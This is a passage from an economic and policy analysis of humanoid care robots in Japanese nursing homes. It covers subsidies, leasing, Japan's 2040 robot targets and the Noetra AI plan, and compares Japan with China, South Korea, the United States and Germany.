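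Even if more homes used the exception, it would give them little reason to buy humanoids, because sensors, headsets and record software meet the technology requirement at a much lower price. A specified facility must also have at least one staff member on duty at night, however many robots it owns.

### A supplement for using technology

The government also introduced a productivity supplement in fiscal 2024, which rewards homes for using technology and does not require them to cut staff. The lower tier pays 10 units per resident a month, and the upper tier pays 100. A unit is worth about ¥10, so a home with 96 residents would receive about ¥115,000 a year at the lower tier or ¥1.15 million at the upper tier.

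A home qualifies for the lower tier if it uses at least one device, such as a monitor, keeps trying to improve the work and reports the results every year. The upper tier requires several kinds of technology, a clear division of tasks and evidence that the home's changes have worked.

In August 2025, 2.7 percent of eligible services claimed the upper tier and 22.1 percent the lower one. Among *tokuyo*, the figures were 2.8 and 31.9 percent. Of the services on the lower tier, 61.6 percent said they could not move up because it was hard to provide monitors for every resident, and 56.3 percent said the same about headsets for all staff. An association of non-profit operators has asked for a tier between the two, according to Fukushi Shimbun.

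At ¥1.15 million a year, the upper tier would cover more than a third of the cost of the ¥10 million robot. But the payment is the same with or without a humanoid. A home that wants the payment would do better to buy the monitors it lacks, and adding a robot after that would not increase the payment.

### What subsidies cover

Japan's main subsidy for care technology pays four-fifths of the price, up to ¥300,000 for most devices and ¥1 million for transfer and bathing aids. The health ministry's rules for fiscal 2026 also allow up to ¥1 million for equipment outside the official categories, if the prefecture agrees that it eases physical strain or saves time. A nursing home that wanted a humanoid to do laundry would probably have to apply under that rule.

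The device prices below are averages from the ministry's survey. The humanoids' grants assume that a prefecture approves them.

| Machine | Price | Largest grant | Left for the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | ¥254,000 | ¥203,000 | ¥51,000 |
| Communication device | ¥394,000 | ¥300,000 | ¥94,000 |
| Transfer aid | ¥570,000 | ¥456,000 | ¥114,000 |
| Bathing machine | ¥3.32 million | ¥1 million | ¥2.32 million |
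| D1 | ¥5 million | ¥1 million | ¥4 million |
| AIREC, once on sale | ¥10 million or more | ¥1 million | ¥9 million or more |

The subsidy covers four-fifths of the price of a typical sensor and at most a tenth of the price of AIREC. A ¥1 million grant would lower the break-even point for the robot in the first example only from 11.4 to 10.7 hours a day.

Homes that buy several devices at once can get much larger subsidies. If the devices work together with care-record software, a prefecture may set a subsidy ceiling of ¥4 million to ¥10 million for the whole package. Chiba Prefecture gives the example of 40 monitors and their network, which cost ¥10 million and receive ¥7.5 million, so the home pays ¥2.5 million. A home that bought a single humanoid at the same price would pay ¥9 million.

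The prefecture could perhaps include a humanoid in such a package if it judged the robot equivalent to a listed type of device, such as a monitor. A patrol robot like cinnamon is more likely to qualify than a laundry robot. But under the rules, prefectures are to prioritize monitors, headsets and record software, because these have already been shown to save working time.

Prototypes do not qualify for buyer subsidies because the maker must publish a price and put the product on general sale. Oita Prefecture explains that this condition is meant to exclude research models. The subsidies can therefore help a humanoid spread once it is on the market, but they cannot pay for the trials that would show whether it works.

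Higher subsidy ceilings would not necessarily lead homes to buy humanoids. The French news site Actu Alt Plus, in *Japon* (2026), reports that the ceiling for lifting machines is more than three times the one for sensors, and homes still chose sensors. A subsidy also changes who pays for a robot without making it more useful. The national government pays four-fifths of each grant and the prefecture pays the rest, so taxpayers bear part of the loss if the robot saves less than it costs.

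### Renting instead of buying

A home that cannot afford to pay ¥10 million upfront might be able to afford a monthly rent. Renting is already common for simpler machines. Wang Yan reports that some patrol robots in China rent for nearly 80,000 yuan a year, and exoskeletons in Guangzhou and Shanghai for about 800 yuan a month. The Japanese companion robot PALRO costs about $5,500 to buy or $250 a month to rent, so renting is cheaper for anyone who keeps it for less than 22 months.

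Being able to give up a robot is valuable when so many disappoint. An elder-care centre in Beijing tried more than 40 kinds of robot and dropped over ten of them within five months. One of those dropped, a lifelike robot that exchanged lines of poetry with visitors and cost 700,000 to 800,000 yuan, lasted a week.

Falling prices are another reason to rent. Unitree's average price fell by about 70 percent between 2023 and 2025, although some of that may reflect a shift towards smaller models. The Kuafu series from Leju, another Chinese maker, is a better guide. Its average price fell by 26 percent in 2025, according to Gasgoo.

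If the price of the ¥10 million robot fell at that rate, a new one would cost ¥7.4 million a year later. The home's own robot, with four of its five years left, would be worth no more than about ¥6 million. Its first year would have cost ¥4 million in lost value and ¥1 million in upkeep, more than the ¥4.2 million it saved. A home can therefore be better off waiting for a lower price even when a robot passes the break-even test. This could delay sales to nursing homes for several years, even if the robots work well.

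Renting transfers this loss to the leasing company, which will charge for it. The rent also has to cover the robots that customers send back, so over five years a reliable robot will usually cost more to rent than to buy. Renting doesn't improve $s$ or $v$ either. If a robot saves ¥2 million of work a year and rents for ¥250,000 a month, renting makes it easier for a nursing home to start using one, but the home loses ¥1 million a year.

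Subsidy rules may also favour buying. Aomori Prefecture covers lease payments for tablets and computers used with care software, but only those that fall within the fiscal year. If prefectures treated robots the same way, a grant would cover at most one year of a five-year lease.

### Who gains from fewer injuries and resignations

The main benefit of a robot may be that carers have fewer bad backs or stay in the job longer. Technology seems to help staff much more often than it improves finances. In the ministry's survey, 61.2 percent of services claiming the productivity supplement said that staff were under less strain, but only 12.4 percent said that fewer people had resigned and 10.0 percent that their finances had improved.

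When a carer injures their back, public accident insurance pays for treatment and much of the lost wages. The carer suffers the pain and may lose their career, while the home has to cover the shifts and may need to recruit. If a home bought a robot that prevented such injuries, most of the savings would therefore go to the insurance system and the carer. Without subsidies, homes will tend to buy fewer of these machines than would be worthwhile for everyone combined. This is a good argument for subsidising lifting equipment, but a weaker one for subsidising a robot that folds towels, because it would prevent fewer injuries.

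Homes keep more of the benefit when fewer staff resign. Those that recruit permanent staff through agencies spend an average of ¥3.48 million a year on fees. In the example where the robot works only eight hours a day, it loses ¥0.9 million a year, so it would break even if it also reduced those fees by about a quarter. That is possible, but the home would find out only after buying the robot, and staff might dislike it.

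Few *tokuyo* can afford to take that chance. Their average margin was 0.7 percent in fiscal 2025, and 49.1 percent lost money, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Day-Service Margins Fall from 6.2% to 1.4%* (2026). A home that takes in ¥537 million a year would have ¥3.8 million left at that margin, so the ¥10 million robot would cost more than two and a half years of surplus.

The insurance could fill the gap by paying homes higher fees, but the finance ministry's council considers care providers' finances strong compared with the past and with other industries. Its assessment covers providers as a whole, whose average margin was 4.3 percent. If the government takes this view, it is unlikely to raise every home's fees to pay for robots.

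Private fee-paying homes can charge their residents for the robot instead. Its cost of ¥3 million a year, spread over 60 residents, comes to about ¥4,200 each a month. Some families would pay that for a home that seemed modern or had carers with more time. A private operator could therefore buy humanoids that fail the break-even test if the robots attract residents, so early sales to such homes will be weak evidence that the robots save labour.

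## Japan's humanoid programmes compared with those of other countries

Japan's subsidies would cover only a small part of a humanoid's price, but the government plans to spend far more on the technology behind such robots than it spends on helping care homes buy equipment. Its plans put care after factories and warehouses. China's government is also promoting humanoids for elder care, and China has a much larger humanoid industry.

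### From care devices to general-purpose robots

Japanese policy on care robots began with machines for single tasks. In 2013 the government started funding companies that developed equipment for a few priority areas of care, such as transfers, toileting and monitoring. The New Robot Strategy of 2015 widened the effort to the whole economy, and another robot plan followed in 2019.

The government now thinks those plans achieved less than it had hoped. Its *AI Robotics Strategy* (2026) gives two main reasons. Too few engineering firms could install robots and keep them running in workplaces that were hard to automate. Demand also stayed too small for makers to invest in mass production, so prices stayed high and put off more buyers. Few of the many trials led to regular use on a large scale.

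Bed sensors have spread much further, but they are easy to install and cost about ¥250,000 each. A humanoid costs many times more, and someone has to adjust its software to each building, so cost and installation would both be bigger problems.

### Research money for humanoids

AIREC, the robot that lifted a mannequin, comes from the Moonshot programme, which started in 2020 and funds research with very long-term goals. The programme's Goal 3 is to have robots by 2050 that learn on their own and work alongside people. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat describes a newer call under this goal for projects on general-purpose humanoids that act autonomously. Two or three large projects can each get up to ¥3 billion over the five years to November 2030, and others can get smaller sums. If every project received the maximum, the total would be about ¥14 billion, which is less than one Chinese company,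 UBTECH, took in from full-size humanoids in 2025.

The call is for robots that can do many jobs, so care has to compete with other uses. The projects end around when the head of the AIREC project hopes to see that robot in hospitals and care homes. Better prototypes may well exist by then, but nursing homes will also need a product they can afford and a company that can repair it.

Moonshot also supports robots that people control remotely. More than 180 people with disabilities have operated robots at travelling cafés in Japan and abroad, serving over 160,000 customers. This is encouraging for jobs that consist mainly of talking, such as welcoming visitors to a nursing home, but less relevant to laundry or lifting.

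### Ten million robots, 700,000 of them for care

In May 2026 the government revised its strategy and set a target of 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040. A summary of the first version, from March, does not include that target. The government also wants Japanese companies to hold more than 30 percent of a world market that it expects to reach ¥60 trillion.

The government's sector roadmap gives a much smaller number of robots for care than *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country* (Udinmwen, 2026), whose summary says Japan wants "millions of robots" to help care for older people. Some press coverage like this makes the Noetra plan sound like a plan for elder care.

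| Sector | Target for 2030 | Target for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2.21 million |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1.53 million |
| Care | no target | 700,000 |
| Construction | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |

Care accounts for 7 percent of the robots in the strategy, less than a third of manufacturing's share. The strategy also covers four-legged robots and cart-like mobile robots, so the care robots need not be humanoids, although some headlines call them that.

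Even 700,000 robots would be about one for every four care workers that Japan expects to need in 2040. Japan has about 36,000 residential homes of the main kinds, so if all the robots went to them, each would have about 20 on average. Many of these are small group homes that could not use that many. The target therefore makes sense only if the robots are small and cheap or if a large share of them work in private homes, which the roadmap also covers.

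Keeping 700,000 robots in use would mean buying 140,000 a year if each lasted five years. At the price of ZEALS's D1, those would cost ¥700 billion. Wang Yan reports that subsidies for care technology more than doubled between fiscal 2021 and 2023, but only to ¥12.2 billion. Even at ¥1 million per robot, a year's purchases would cost more than eleven times that subsidy. Officials calculated the targets assuming that all the necessary policy support would be available, so they are better evidence of ambition than of likely sales.

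### Care comes after factories and before housework

The roadmap sorts robot work by difficulty. Until about 2030, officials want to concentrate on robots that patrol or move things, and leave work that needs skilled fingers until later. In care, the early tasks are serving and clearing meals, cleaning and tidying rooms, and keeping records. Transfers, bathing, dressing and toileting come after about 2030. Laundry, which Enactic has chosen for its robot Ena, is not on the list of care tasks.

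Even the early care tasks depend partly on technology from other industries. Companies have begun to introduce robots that carry goods in factories and warehouses and clean shops. Officials expect developers to adapt this technology to care by adding, among other things, better ways of protecting people nearby. They therefore expect nursing homes to start using these robots after they have been shown to work elsewhere.

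Meals and cleaning are harder for robots than they look on a list of simple tasks. Many care beds have almost no gap underneath, so the roadmap suggests robots that move the bed to clean. A robot that brings lunch has to take a lift, get past the furniture and put the tray on the resident's own table, which needs something like fingers. It should also notice whether the resident is asleep. Moving beds and placing trays are good reasons to give a robot arms, which a floor-cleaning robot lacks.

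The strategy's 18 sectors do not include housework in private homes, where the government hopes robots will spread once they can do a wider range of tasks. This order supports the claim that nursing homes will use such robots before private homes do, but it counts against the stronger claim that nursing homes will use them before factories do. The Japanese government puts care later than factories even though it has strong reasons to be optimistic about care.

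The order could change if technology for care improved faster than expected, but care also faces legal and financial obstacles. Officials name three barriers to investment: fixed care fees, unclear safety categories, and uncertainty over who is responsible when a robot injures a resident. Japanese safety rules also require fences or similar protection around industrial robots with motors above 80 watts if they could endanger workers, and a fenced robot could not serve lunch to residents. Ministries are still working out what rules AI robots should follow.

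The health ministry's labour-saving plan for care (2025) is more cautious. It relies on software for records and care plans, and on monitors that help staff decide when to visit a room at night. Because the ministry is in charge of care insurance, its preference for simpler equipment may matter more to nursing homes than the headline target does.

### What Noetra is for

Noetra, a group of companies including SoftBank and Sony, will develop a Japanese AI model for robots. According to The Manila Times (2026), the government may provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years, depending on results, and the number of companies investing is likely to rise to 44. AIST, a national research institute, is also taking part, according to *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026).

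Noetra's maximum funding works out at ¥200 billion a year, about 16 times the care technology subsidies in fiscal 2023. That money pays for software that could help robots in every sector, while the subsidies help individual nursing homes buy specific devices.

Better software could help humanoids a great deal, because much of what keeps them from doing laundry or fetching things is that they misjudge objects and rooms. It would help less with AIREC's weak shoulder motors. The strategy also relies on data that companies have collected in Japanese factories for decades. A model trained mainly on factory data may handle parts and boxes well long before it can cope with a wet towel or a resident who reaches for the robot's arm.

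Smaller makers may not have to wait for Noetra. A separate state-funded project plans to publish a test version of an open robot model around June 2027. If Enactic could use it to make Ena fold clothes without an operator, that would be early evidence that national spending on AI helps nursing homes.

### What Enactic has shown

Enactic has so far shown its robot only folding and packing clothes, at least partly under remote control. Seo says the robot is still being developed and tested. The picture of Ena that Enactic gave Sankei Shimbun was an impression of the finished machine.

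The 2028 launch, room cleaning and night watch are still plans. Enactic has about two years to turn good demonstrations of robot hands into a product that can work through a shift. The most convincing next step would be for Ena to do one floor's laundry for a month, and for Enactic to publish how often staff or a remote operator had to step in. A nursing home could then compare Ena's work with a care assistant's.

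Enactic designed Ena for peripheral tasks in care homes from the start, which gives the robot an advantage over many other humanoids and should help with details such as door handles and ramps. But a company that sells only to care homes has fewer customers to spread its costs over than one that also sells to warehouses.

### What donut robotics and Charm Care have shown

Donut Robotics started developing Cinnamon in 2017 as a robot that translated and gave directions at Haneda Airport. Taisuke Ono had founded the company because he wanted a small robot to watch over his mother, who lived far away.

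The trial with Charm Care, which began in July 2026, has produced little public evidence so far. Residents who met the robot responded positively, according to APOC Wire, but this comes from a press release that gives no figures for residents, hours worked or falls. The patrols are ready, but help with nurse calls is still planned.

Some of cinnamon's other achievements have little to do with care. Four of the smaller models danced on stage with a pop group, and the newer cinnamon 2 danced on a television news programme. Dancing requires good balance and joint control, but a robot can rehearse it on an empty stage, whereas a care robot has to stop when someone steps into its path. The government's strategy describes stable walking as a problem even in simple surroundings, where wheeled robots are already common.

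Charm Care's purchase of ¥300 million in shares is a serious commitment, since the same money would buy 60 D1s, but it does not include an order for robots.

The alliance also shows a weakness in Japan's industry, since overseas companies make Cinnamon's hardware. Donut Robotics plans to change the chips and assemble the robot in Japan, but the country would still depend on foreign designs for the body. Nursing homes may not mind if someone nearby can repair the robot.

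### A robot for private homes that starts in a nursing home

Kawasaki's Home LEO is a dog-like robot, not a humanoid, but its route to market is relevant. Ziegler's *Kawasaki Presents a Robot Dog to Support Older People in Japan* (2026) describes it as a helper for older people in their own homes, but Kawasaki is testing it at a private nursing home in Kobe, according to Kobe Shimbun (2026). The robot is meant to notice when someone falls or becomes unwell, and Kawasaki hopes to start selling it in fiscal 2028.

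Testing in nursing homes makes sense for the maker, which can meet many older people in one building with staff on hand. Nursing homes can therefore come first as test sites while private homes become the main market. To predict where robots will work, we need to know which customers the maker has in mind as well as where it runs pilots.

### China's call for humanoids

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Civil Affairs called for widespread use of humanoids, AI and brain-computer interfaces in elder care. It asked companies for products that help with meals, walking, feeding, dressing, hygiene and emergencies, according to Xinhua. Several of these are direct care tasks that Japanese officials have put off until after 2030. But companies could also meet this request with feeding machines or toilet robots, so it does not commit nursing homes to humanoids.

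Local governments in China are helping companies develop care robots. At a training centre in Qingdao, 45 companies are working on 210 products in ten categories, including medicine delivery, companionship and dementia care. Human trainers guide the robots through actions such as grasping objects and turning switches. One robot folds a sweater thousands of times a day. The companies share data and test their products against common standards, which should keep them from each having to solve the same problems alone.

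A count of 210 products is a poor guide to the number of humanoids, though, because the centre also trains robot dogs and tests beds. Officials want to use the data to prepare robots for private homes as well as nursing homes.

In 2025, China's industry and civil affairs ministries opened a national pilot scheme that pairs robot makers with users in private households, neighbourhood centres and care institutions. The scheme could settle part of the dispute about where care robots will arrive first if officials published how many robots were still working in each kind of place after a year. The number of robots delivered would be much less informative, since makers have to deliver some to take part.

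### What a gap of 5.5 million carers means

Supporters of care robots in China often cite a shortage of 5.5 million carers. The figure comes from a report by the industry ministry's centre for promoting software and chips. The centre estimates that China needs about 6 million carers and has about 500,000. About 35 million older people in the country have lost at least part of their ability to look after themselves.

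Families in China do much of the care work without pay, and many could not afford a professional, so Chinese employers do not have 5.5 million jobs to fill. Nursing homes have no reason to buy robots for work they never planned to hire carers to do.

The figure of 6 million carers also fits private homes better than nursing homes. If all 7.68 million beds in China's care institutions and neighbourhood facilities were full, and had as many carers and nurses per resident as an average *tokuyo* in Japan, they would need about 3.8 million staff. More than 2 million of the 6 million carers would then have to work elsewhere, mostly in people's own homes. So although the shortage gives China a strong reason to want cheaper care, it is only weak evidence that humanoids will arrive in nursing homes first.

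### Cheap robots and a new payer

China's clearest advantage is price. Its humanoids cost less than foreign ones on average, and its makers have cut the price of simpler machines even faster. Wang Yan describes a robot from Jiangsu called Datou Aliang, which once cost about 300,000 yuan. Its maker limited it to a few jobs, such as night rounds and medication reminders, and cut the price to less than 20,000 yuan (about 440,000 yen). Nearly 300 institutions now have one.

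This is a small share of China's institutions, but no known humanoid has spread nearly as widely in nursing homes. The spread also suggests that low manufacturing costs may help single-purpose devices at least as much as humanoids. A nursing home could buy eleven of these robots for the price of one D1.

China has extended trials of long-term care insurance from 49 cities to 70. In Binzhou, a city in Shandong, the insurance has begun to cover the rental of some care equipment, and some users pay only about 17 yuan a month. If insurance covered robots on similar terms, private households could afford machines that now make economic sense only when many residents share them. That would help sales but weaken the case that humanoid care robots will arrive first in nursing homes.

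### South Korea, the United States and Germany

South Korea is ageing faster than Japan and has had public long-term care insurance since 2008. Many of its foreign carers are ethnic Koreans from China, and the government has begun to let some foreign graduates of Korean colleges work in care. So far, though, the main news about robots in its nursing homes has been of agreements and plans.

Hwang reports that one partner in SK Intellix's planned wellness robot trials, Daesang Wellife, has a sales network that reaches about three-quarters of South Korea's care facilities and long-stay hospitals. Daesang Wellife plans to sell the robot service together with nutrition products, which could be an easier way into nursing homes than selling an unfamiliar machine by itself. The care company Caring has turned to a Chinese start-up for its humanoid, which suggests that Korean homes will not necessarily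 buy Korean robots.

The United States has strong humanoid makers but no universal public insurance for long-term care. Medicaid, a public programme for people with low incomes, pays for most long-stay nursing home residents, often after they have spent their savings. Assisted living residents more often pay for themselves. Immigrants do much of the care work, although the country has no special visa for care aides.

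American operators use simpler machines. According to Wang Yan, nearly 100 retirement communities have introduced a total of more than 100 cleaning robots. Some facilities regularly use the social robot Robin, and researchers are studying the humanoid companion Abi in a dementia unit. American makers of working humanoids such as Digit and Neo have so far concentrated on factories, warehouses and households.

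Germany has the oldest population of these countries after Japan. Its care insurance pays a fixed contribution towards nursing home charges, and residents or the welfare system cover the rest. A home that bought an expensive robot could therefore pass the cost on to its residents. Germany also recruits carers abroad more actively than Japan or South Korea, which gives homes another way to fill their posts.

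The Workerbot9 project that Müller describes is meant for a hospital. Success there would not show whether the robot suits a nursing home, where residents stay for years and there are fewer technicians.

### The five countries compared

| | Japan | China | South Korea | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share aged 65 or over | 29.6% | 15.9% | 21.6% | 18.9% | about 25% |
| Where people get care | Own homes, day centres and many nursing homes | Mostly at home, from family | Own homes, nursing homes and long-stay hospitals | Mostly at home; also assisted living and nursing homes | Mostly at home; also nursing homes |
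| Who pays | Care insurance at fixed prices, plus residents | Mostly families; care insurance in 70 trial cities | Care insurance, plus residents | Families and Medicaid | Care insurance up to a fixed sum, then residents or welfare |
| Openness to migrant carers | Growing, mostly through temporary visas | Very low; homes rely on Chinese workers | Limited but growing | Many immigrant carers, but no special visa | High; active recruitment abroad |
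| Humanoid industry | Small start-ups; strong parts makers | Large, with low prices | Large industrial groups are investing | Strong, aimed at factories and households | A few makers; strong industrial suppliers |
| Most advanced known use in a nursing home | Cinnamon on trial in one home; sensors in routine use | Press reports of humanoid pilots; simple patrol robots in wider use | Agreement to test a robot that is not a humanoid | Robin in regular use; Abi in a study | No known working humanoid; current project is for a hospital |

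### Ageing, industry or payment

Payment seems to best explain what nursing homes use every day, while industry better explains where companies test humanoids. Population ageing explains both less well.

China has far more activity around humanoids for care than Germany, even though Germany's share of people over 65 is about nine percentage points higher. This suggests that ageing is not the main factor. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a strong link between ageing and the use of factory robots, but that was over two decades and with machines that already worked. Humanoids may be too new for ageing to have had the same effect. For now, ageing mainly explains why governments are interested in them.

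China's strong robotics industry better explains its position. Chinese makers can supply cheap robots for pilots, and officials encourage them to look for uses in care. But the United States also has a strong industry, and American makers have mostly pursued other uses. A nursing home can also run a trial without a large domestic industry. Charm Care got its humanoid from a small Japanese company that uses foreign hardware.

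Daily use of robots depends more closely on what homes can afford. Japanese homes have bought equipment that fits within the subsidies. Chinese institutions, many with thin profits, have bought a patrol robot whose maker cut its price by more than 90%. In American retirement communities, where many residents pay their own fees, operators can afford cleaning and companion robots if these save labour or attract customers. None of this spending has yet led to humanoids doing routine physical work, so we cannot tell whether more funding would be enough to achieve that.

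Five countries are also too few to separate the causes. Japan and China, for example, differ in population age, insurance, wages and industry. A better test would compare similar Chinese cities, some where care insurance pays for robot rental and some where it does not. Both groups would have the same robots on sale, so if the cities with coverage used many more of them, the insurance would be the likely reason.

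Migration does not explain the pattern well either. Japan has been hiring more foreign carers while buying more equipment, and China has few foreign carers but uses little care technology. According to the report that puts the shortage of carers at 5.5 million, specialised care robots have reached only about 1.2 percent of their potential users in China.

### Whether Japan still leads

Japan probably still leads in the everyday use of care technology. Nearly half of its residential services have monitoring equipment, and researchers have studied the effects of such equipment for years. Equally detailed national figures are hard to find for the other four countries, so the size of the lead is uncertain. In research, Japan is at or near the front in one of the hardest care tasks, as AIREC has transferred a mannequin unaided.

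Japan leads in industrial robots but not in humanoids. Its companies had 65.9 percent of the world market for industrial robots in 2022, according to slides from Japan's industry ministry (2026). In service robots, which work outside factories, they had 11.7 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for American companies and 33.3 percent for Chinese ones. The service market was also three and a half times as large as the industrial one. The service figures include drones, where China is especially strong, so they probably exaggerate how far Japan is behind in indoor robots.

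In its strategy, the government blames a small domestic market outside factories and a slow response to modular robots, which companies can assemble from standard parts and software. Nursing homes could help with the first problem by becoming steady customers. But they are poorly suited to buying an unfinished product, because many lose money and all must protect their residents.

Importing robots might get humanoids into Japanese nursing homes sooner than waiting for a fully Japanese model. Japanese companies could add software, training and repairs to cheaper foreign machines, much as Donut Robotics is trying to do. But this conflicts with the government's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Japanese security firms already face pressure to buy expensive domestic robots for reasons of economic security. Officials could easily apply the same reasoning to nursing homes, because care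 robots carry cameras into bedrooms. Japanese nursing homes would then have to pay more for a humanoid, or wait longer for one, than nursing homes in China.
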